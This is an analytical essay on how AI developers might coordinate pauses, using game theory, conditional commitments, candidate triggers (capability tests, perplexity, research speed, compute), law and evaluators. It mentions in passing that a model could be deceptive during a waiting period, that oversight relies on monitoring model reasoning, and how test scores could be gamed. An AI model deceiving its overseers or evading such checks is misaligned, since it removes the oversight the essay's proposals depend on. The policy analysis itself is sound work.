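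The firms use a trigger strategy. If the price falls below a set level, all of them raise output for a fixed number of periods, then return to the agreement. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this, but they have to raise output anyway, because cheating would be profitable if a low price had no consequences.

The pause game works the same way if the developers play it every quarter and can see only a shared signal, such as the electricity used by each other's data centres. Suppose the signal raises an alarm in 10 per cent of quarters when both sides pause and in 60 per cent when one secretly races. After an alarm, both race openly for two quarters and then pause again. A pause lasts ten quarters on average, so the developers race one sixth of the time and their average payoff is about 2.67 a quarter.

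Cheating for one quarter gains a developer 1 but raises the chance of an alarm by 50 percentage points. An alarm leads to two quarters of racing, which bring in 1 each instead of the average 2.67, a total loss of about 3.3, ignoring discounting. The expected loss from cheating is therefore about 1.7, which is more than the gain, so cheating is not worthwhile. If the race lasted only one quarter, the expected loss would be about 0.9, and both developers would cheat.

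A less reliable signal requires a much longer punishment. If secret racing raised the chance of an alarm only from 10 to 20 per cent, the race would have to last at least ten quarters. The developers would then spend half their time racing although neither had ever cheated. If the chance rose by 5 percentage points or less, no punishment of any fixed length would be enough.

A pause is harder to protect this way than a cartel. A price war costs the firms some profit, whereas racing brings back the danger that the pause was meant to prevent. A single secret race might also win a lasting advantage or cause an irreversible accident, and it would then be too late to punish anyone. The developers would also be tempted to forgive each alarm, because they know it is false and can agree to waive the penalty. Better monitoring is safer than forgiving alarms, since it lets the developers respond to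 actual cheating and spend less time punishing each other by mistake.

The resemblance to a cartel is also a legal problem. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might slow down and try to coordinate with other laboratories. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* notes that an industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges.

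### Waiting for everyone else

Governments have often made promises that depend on what their rivals do. In March 2007 the leaders of the European Union promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever others did. They offered a 30 per cent cut if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. Australia later made a similar offer, with a cut of 5 per cent whatever others did and up to 25 per cent if they did enough.

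The EU never moved its 2020 target to 30 per cent. Its offer did not define "comparable" or name an outside judge, so the governments that would bear the extra cost also decided whether the condition had been met. Other countries also could not tell how much effort would satisfy those governments. EU emissions in 2020 were about 31 per cent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. Much of the extra cut that the EU had held back as a bargaining chip was therefore possible without a deal, although nobody could have been sure of that in 2007.

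The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much more exact condition. It comes into force only after 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors, have ratified it. India, one of the 44, had already said that it would not sign. The U.S. Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which raised the number of named states that had not ratified the treaty to nine.

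Requiring every named state to ratify protects each from giving up tests while others continue, but it also gives each a veto. If each of 44 states were 95 per cent likely to ratify, independently of the others, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that all 44 ratify and about a 93 per cent chance that at least 40 do. But a threshold of 40 could let the treaty take effect without the four states whose tests matter most.

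The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may have influenced governments even though it has not taken effect. Between its opening for signature and 2024, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests. A worldwide network of sensors already monitors for explosions, so governments can check one another's conduct. But until the treaty takes effect, they cannot demand on-site inspections, its most useful means of settling a doubtful signal.

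The National Popular Vote compact among American states has a threshold that does not depend on any particular state joining. Members promise to give their presidential electors to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, but only once they together hold 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election. A state that joins early risks nothing, because it keeps its old rules until then. Maine joined in April 2024, bringing the total to 209 electoral votes.

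The compact comes close to the devices in the theorem, because its members enact nearly identical laws and anyone can read them and add up the members' electoral votes. A state that withdraws in the last six months of a president's term remains bound for that election. The real test of the promise would be enforcing this clause against a state whose voters preferred the losing candidate, and no court has had to do that yet.

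### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In the pause game, developers are tempted to race because being ahead is valuable. If a laggard gives up, the leader is under less pressure and can take more care. OpenAI's promise to stop competing can only add restraint, so OpenAI cannot use it as an excuse to lower its standards. But OpenAI would have to admit that its rival is both ahead and trustworthy, and each admission would be damaging. The trigger gives specific odds and a time period, but these describe a forecast that no outsider could check. Because the trigger is described only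 as "typical", OpenAI could also choose a different one when the time comes.

The clause is also written for a race with a clear leader. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. When one of them has an even chance of success within two years, several probably do, and each could sincerely expect the others to stand aside.

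### OpenAI's permission to adjust

Under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

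There is a reasonable argument for making a safety commitment conditional on what rivals do. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, refusing them the same help may prevent little harm and only drive honest customers away. The argument is weaker for dangers that arise separately in each model. Suppose two developers without safeguards each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of a model. The chance of at least one loss is 19 per cent. If one developer's safeguards remove its risk, the chance falls to 10 per cent, even if the other developer adds none.

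In principle, a threat to relax standards could also discourage rivals from cutting corners, as the threat to race does in the pause game. But this clause is a poor threat, because OpenAI "may" adjust but does not have to, and a rival cannot work out what it would lose. The clause is more likely to let OpenAI lower its standards part of the way toward those of a careless competitor. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standards of all the others, as far as each company's own judgement about overall risk allowed.

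OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under the framework, after advice from an internal safety group. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had acknowledged an adjustment, but would have to trust the company about most of the rest. The announcement sets no condition for restoring the old requirements if the rival later improves its safeguards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI still applied it to a new model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

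### Anthropic's offer to pause if others do

Anthropic, whose own safety policy also takes competitors into account, made an offer closer to "I pause if you pause" in June 2026. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it said it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a prediction about its own behaviour, not a commitment. Its requirements were also demanding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes it as saying that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

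The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's conditional pledge as one it will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. That objection is fair if Anthropic only waits, but a company can influence whether rivals meet the condition by spending money to make its own conduct visible. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed, without waiting for rivals, to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and has begun working with them. This is better evidence that Anthropic wants to cooperate than the June statement, which required almost nothing of the company.

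The same essay gives a reason for doubt, because in it Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He does favour slowing down. If a developer doesn't prefer a joint pause to a joint race, the pause game doesn't describe its choice, and better verification would not make it stop. Such a company may find it easier to keep a promise to observe common limits, such as those in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), than a promise to pause.

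### A walkout by researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, would bind employees instead of companies. A researcher would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier laboratory signed the same statement. The author leaves both numbers open and suggests counting seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety research.

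The plan begins with a survey of whether any version would attract enough people. If one did, a website would verify where signatories worked but keep their names secret until the trigger fired. It would publish the number of signatures at each laboratory without naming the laboratory. As with the popular vote compact, early signatories would not have to act alone. They could also see the threshold approaching and prepare for it. But the author expects to need some way of revoking a pledge, so nervous signatories could use the same warning to withdraw.

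Secrecy is difficult to guarantee because the author has no sure way to check a work email address without the employer finding out. After the trigger fires, signatories could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse. The trigger also only counts signatures and cannot force anyone to leave, although publishing the names would make it embarrassing to stay.

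Requiring N signatures from *each* laboratory gives every laboratory a veto, like the one in the test-ban treaty. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching N, all seven would do so about 21 per cent of the time. An employer or a government could block the walkout by frightening the staff of one laboratory. Dropping the most reluctant laboratories would make the trigger easier to reach. However, one commenter on the proposal estimated that the developers he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need researchers from xAI to take part. He also suggested that progress might depend more on computing resources than on researchers. The author replied that laboratories were generally thought to still need their researchers, but that a walkout might not be able to have a major effect for much longer.

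The author argues that even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and so weaken the case for industry self-regulation. But failure would be weak evidence of what researchers want. Someone who favours a pause may refuse to sign for fear of losing a job or a visa, and the staff of a single laboratory could keep the trigger from firing however many people signed elsewhere.

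## Which triggers have been proposed for pausing or shutting down AI, and could they be checked?

The researchers' pledge would take effect once enough people had signed it, but most proposed triggers for halting AI depend on what a model can do, how well it predicts text, how much it speeds up research, or how much computing power went into it. An outsider could check some of these far more easily than others.

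### Dangerous capabilities

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky illustrates if-then commitments, which he helped develop, with a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The condition, which he calls a tripwire, is that the model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat determined attempts to get this advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that cannot meet these terms must not deploy or even keep the model until it can. This probably means pausing development when the tripwire looks close and resuming when the safeguards are ready.

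The ideal check would be an experiment in which researchers recruit capable people with no relevant training, give some of them the model, and see whether they can produce the weapon more often than the rest. Nobody could responsibly run that experiment. A laboratory could come close by using a harmless pathogen that is about as hard to handle, but that takes a lot of money and time. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published later in 2024, Karnofsky uses the term "limit evals" for tests demanding enough that passing them would be a reason to treat the model as dangerous. Most testing is much cheaper, something like a set of biology questions.

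Cheap tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer a student's questions about viruses is unlikely to be able to coach a weapon-maker, but many models that can answer them could not do so either. Suppose that 2 per cent of models have the dangerous capability, and that 99 per cent of those do well on a quiz, as do 60 per cent of harmless models. The chance that a model is dangerous is then about 0.05 per cent after a poor result and just over 3 per cent after a good one. The higher figure is still below the 5 per cent threshold for stopping when a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Once nearly every new model does well, the quiz no longer helps identify safe models, and somebody has to pay for a harder test.

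Even the reassurance from a low score depends on how hard the testers try, because a model may do much better with different prompts, extra training or more tools. If weak testing let 20 per cent of dangerous models fail the quiz, the chance of danger after a low score would be about 1 per cent, twenty times the earlier figure. A model can also score too high because it has memorised similar questions. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest the capability is near. A wider buffer catches more dangerous models but also holds back more harmless ones.

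Developers run most of these tests themselves. An outside tester such as the UK's AI Security Institute can repeat them, but it needs a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests and enough time to get the best performance from it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to write instructions of this kind. Each would name the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their plans. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds, tests and release conditions, so an outsider could check whether a plan existed but not easily whether the company was following it. Even a detailed plan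 could leave the company's response unspecified. Karnofsky notes, for example, that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework did not specify which safeguards went with which level of capability.

Under these plans, a company that finds a danger stops alone while its rivals carry on. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett tried to remove that disadvantage in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their proposal, if a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research and the other developers, once notified, pause related work. The developers resume after they have analysed the capability and put adequate precautions in place. The paper considers a voluntary scheme backed by public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal duty.

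If one company's test stopped work at several companies, a developer that honestly reported a danger would lose revenue but would not fall behind its competitors. It would still have a reason to avoid looking for the danger, and its competitors would have a reason to dispute its findings. A shared auditor would help most with these problems, because it could test every developer's models in the same way without relying on developers to report dangers themselves.

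### Stopping now or stopping later

Some people think AI developers should pause now rather than wait for a trigger. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, asked all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied in *RSPs are pauses done right* that a pause needs a condition for ending it, which a company's safety policy can supply. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but that he was less sure about a pause that only some developers joined.

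His later primer defends the conditional version as a compromise between people who expect the danger soon and people who doubt it will ever come. The first group can expect safeguards soon, and the second can expect little more than tests. The compromise works only if the tests give warning in time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Amodei proposes to slow down, but that a driver who does not know where the edge is should stop the car.

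How much this matters depends on the size of the disaster. In the first section's example, never taking precautions did better than always taking them, because precautions lost 20, while the danger had a 10 per cent chance of arising and would destroy only 100. If the danger would destroy 1,000, waiting for a trigger that catches a share s of dangers loses 100 − 98s on average, leaving out false alarms and the cost of testing. Stopping at once loses 20, so waiting is better only if the trigger would catch more than about 82 per cent of dangers. Nobody has shown that current tests are that reliable for the kinds of disaster in question.

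In October 2025, another open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Because the ban needs no trigger to begin, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. But the letter named nobody to certify a consensus, which is harder to establish than almost anything a capability test measures.

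### Predictive power

A capability test can look only for dangers that somebody has already imagined. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that does not require a list of dangers. A language model reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came i-th, then over n tokens

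log-perplexity = −(1/n)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

Perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to the uncertainty between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores in the first column of figures below, which are for internal OpenAI code kept out of training. The other two columns follow from these scores if the logarithms are natural, as they usually are in this field.

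| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | above 45% |
| A model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative" abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

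Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He asked for a standard that specifies "a first limit on development" (NDTV Profit, *'Perplexity'*, 2026) but named neither a limit nor a date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

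A large advantage of this measure over capability tests is that developers could stop before reaching the limit, instead of finding out afterwards what a model can do. They track its prediction error throughout training, and the error usually falls fairly predictably as they add data and computing power. If new abilities come mainly from better prediction, as Pachocki believes, the limit would also cover abilities that nobody has foreseen.

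He concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's figures in his newsletter thezvi, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, because OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. Apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, most of the models released in those years would have stayed within a limit set a little beyond GPT-4's score. The proposal would have had to rely on its "other measurements" to catch them.

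The link between particular scores and particular abilities is also uncertain. The mathematical results came from the model that scored 0.76, but OpenAI's models were improving in many other ways at the same time. PYMNTS cites a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model can lower its score by becoming more confident about tokens it already predicted correctly, without predicting any more tokens correctly.

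Mint's *Explained* also lists Pachocki's objection that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, which is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. Moving from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest score for this code were 0.60, but only a quarter if it were 0.40. A drafter choosing the next limit therefore does not know how large an improvement it permits.

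Scores from different developers are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens scores 1.00 per token, and one that splits it into 200 scores 1.25. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by the length of the passage instead, which gives both models about 0.36 bits per byte. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's because both companies divide text the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test data. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

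Microsoft's result shows that the measurement takes few resources for anyone with access to the model and the text. Enforcing a limit would be harder. A developer could keep its reported score above the limit by submitting a weaker version of its model, so an inspector would have to confirm that the tested weights were the ones in use. The inspector should also choose fresh text, because if the test data leaked into training, the score would fall without any real gain in ability and the trigger would fire falsely.

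On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a broader version of this policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. The first threshold should concern whether people can still oversee what models do.

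Diario TI also reports the objection that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule. These omissions matter more because the limit is meant to change, and companies that want to continue would be judging whether their own safeguards justified raising it.

### The speed of AI-assisted research

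Amodei wants to control how quickly one model helps to build the next. In the extreme form, models would design their successors without human involvement, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. He does not think today's models can do this, but he thinks they may soon be able to. In the same November essay in which he calls a pause infeasible, he sets out five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit. A developer that finished training a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

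Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety work is exempt. Unless someone extends the wait, it ends on a fixed date without anyone having to show that the model is safe.

Dewi Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much superintelligence would be delayed if researchers had to wait before using each new AI model. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. For example, if a new model made research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, researchers using the old one during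 a 60-day wait would still complete work that would take 40 days with the new one. They would lose 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six generations.

Gould and Bostock compare their result with Amodei's argument in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Häggström also assumes that six more generations separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, which he considers optimistic. Six of Anthropic's waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during them.

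These estimates depend on a forecast and do not count what staff could learn during the wait. Two weeks may be enough for staff to notice that a model is deceptive or careless before it has written much of its successor's code. But a rule that sets only a fixed number of days would also need to specify what happens if they do.

The wait is also hard to check. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides where safety research ends and capability research begins, although much work serves both. Anthropic also decides which models "advance the frontier". If the law required the wait, a developer could delay declaring that training had finished, or use the new model to improve an old one and then use the old one instead. An inspector would need records of which projects used which model, and would have to understand the projects well enough to classify them, which few people outside a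 laboratory could do.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. An index of benchmark scores gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but had little confidence in that number.

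METR said the estimate might be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to grade and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic employees gave much more dramatic answers in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model thought AI made them around 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them little thought and one person's speed does not carry over to a whole company.

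A trigger based on this measurement would be hard to apply. If the law required a halt when a developer doubled its earlier pace, the confidence interval would leave room for the developer and the regulator to disagree about whether it had. Evidence from public models would understate the change. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7, and METR reached a higher one by including models that the company had not released. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that, with only the public models, a reader could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

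The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. If all three had counted as frontier models, a 90-day wait would have kept the first out of capability research until October, when the other two were finished or nearly finished. Researchers would have been working one or two models behind. This would slow them more than a 14-day wait, but it still wouldn't stop them from training new models.

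### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest of these quantities to know in advance. Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Legislators have mostly used operation counts to decide which developers have extra duties. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would instead forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

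Large training runs leave physical traces. Completing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical peak speed. With cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, more power than 30,000 American homes use. Satellites can spot a building of that size and its cooling equipment, even in a country that refuses inspectors. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model, running an old one for customers or forecasting the weather.

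Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect secret training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a trace of the weights it was working on, and its owner would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would check the traces from a random sample of chips against those records. If a secret run used 10 per cent of the chips, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. The method requires tamper-proof hardware, a complete register of chips, and access to chips abroad. Smuggled chips would never be in the sample. Amodei supports a Chip Security bill in Congress, according to thezvi. The version introduced in 2025 would have required exported chips to report their location, which would help maintain the register but would not show what the chips were doing.

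The larger weakness of computing power as a trigger is that better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. A cap on computing power might have kept every model smaller, but the acceleration that worried METR would not have triggered it. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus gives this as a reason to prefer perplexity as a trigger, since it improves whether the gain comes from more chips or better training methods.

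### What the law lets an authority stop

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered AI models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the means to promptly halt the training and every copy of the model under its control. Operators of large data centres would have needed similar means to stop customers' work. The developer would also have had to describe the conditions in which it would order a shutdown, but the bill let the developer choose those conditions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost even when they posed little risk, and could miss dangerous smaller ones.

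The European Union's AI Act goes further once a model is on the market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. The Commission can examine such a model, appoint independent experts to help, and require its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. These powers became enforceable in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They protect the European market and would not let the Commission stop a training run in the United States.

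California's current law, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so a developer that wrote a pause into its framework and then ignored it would risk a penalty. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, and it can keep its strictest promises outside the framework. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for this law alongside its main safety policy.

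New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The bill legislators first passed would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Neither state's law expressly lets officials halt training. Some narrower laws ban a particular use of AI without restricting the model itself. Illinois, for instance, banned AI therapy in August 2025 and can fine violators up to $10,000.

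Amodei's second principle would fill part of this gap. Public agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models for biological and cyber threats, loss of control and risks to national security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes a regulator that could ban a release, and Diario TI describes one that could also block training. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that this makes the regulator the single point of failure. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects established companies to shape rules that only they can afford to follow. These objections are stronger reasons to limit what the regulator may stop and let courts review its findings than to leave the decision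 to the companies, which have a more direct interest in continuing.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most of the proposed triggers can be checked only by someone with access to a developer's internal models and records. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised this first and OpenAI followed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, encouraged similar steps across the industry. In inspection game terms, an embedded evaluator makes each check easier, which reduces evasion more reliably than a larger fine.

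METR had already tried a narrower kind of access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. Although METR depends on the companies' permission for this access, it has still contradicted one of them in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

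The November study of Anthropic's acceleration went deeper, using data on training, computing power and unreleased models as well as interviews with staff, but it gave the public less to check. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to verify but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but not a good reason to keep them from a second evaluator or a government agency, since either could confirm METR's conclusion without publishing the evidence.

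McCandlish also said that this study was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it does not yet test them. thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving those evaluators everything an employee can see, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Without access to a project's records, an evaluator cannot tell whether its staff used a new model on day 3 or day 15. Evaluators who find a violation must still persuade the company to stop or find an authority that can force it to.

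## What have AI developers done when their own thresholds came near?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built models that approached or crossed thresholds in their own safety policies. Evaluators can warn a company, but the company decides whether to stop. Each company had also written its own policy, judged for itself whether a model met the conditions, and could rewrite the policy at any time.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

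Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a package of safeguards against misuse and theft. Once a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the next package in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause development and deployment until they were. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more about the models that would need them.

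The commitment always had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version, of October 2024, made loosening them much easier. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, though it would also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic itself would judge what counted as equivalent. Its clause lacked the audit of each request that makes Halac and Yared's escape clause work.

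Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and in the October 2024 entry it admitted several small breaches during the first year. Its latest tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline, and some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that the breaches had added very little risk. It also extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush them. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also shows how easily a company can respond to a missed deadline by extending it.

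### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It could no longer make a good case that the model was too weak to help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, though it had no proof that the model could. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. They also limited how fast data could leave the company's network, so that stealing the model's weights would take longer.

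*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives an insider's account of this work. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic full-time that January, mainly to work on the policy. He believes that without something like it, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a goal the company had publicly declared. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort, and he is not a neutral witness, because he helped invent such policies. Even so, this is the clearest case of an if-then commitment changing what a developer did.

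Anthropic made the standard slightly easier to meet on 14 May, eight days before the release. Version 2.2 of its policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only insiders working under pressure from a highly capable state. Karnofsky recalls that some staff had expected the safeguards to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to choose between delaying a model and breaking its policy.

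Further testing by Anthropic did not settle whether Claude was dangerous. By February 2026, the company's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so those tests were no longer informative. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported had ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

When evidence is this unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any probability of danger from 2 to 20 per cent, and that stopping is worthwhile above 5 per cent. A developer must stop if its instructions require it to do so unless it shows that the probability is below 5 per cent, but not if they require it to stop only once somebody shows that the probability is above 5 per cent. In May 2025 Anthropic put the burden of proof on itself, but the only result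 was that it switched on safeguards it had nearly finished building.

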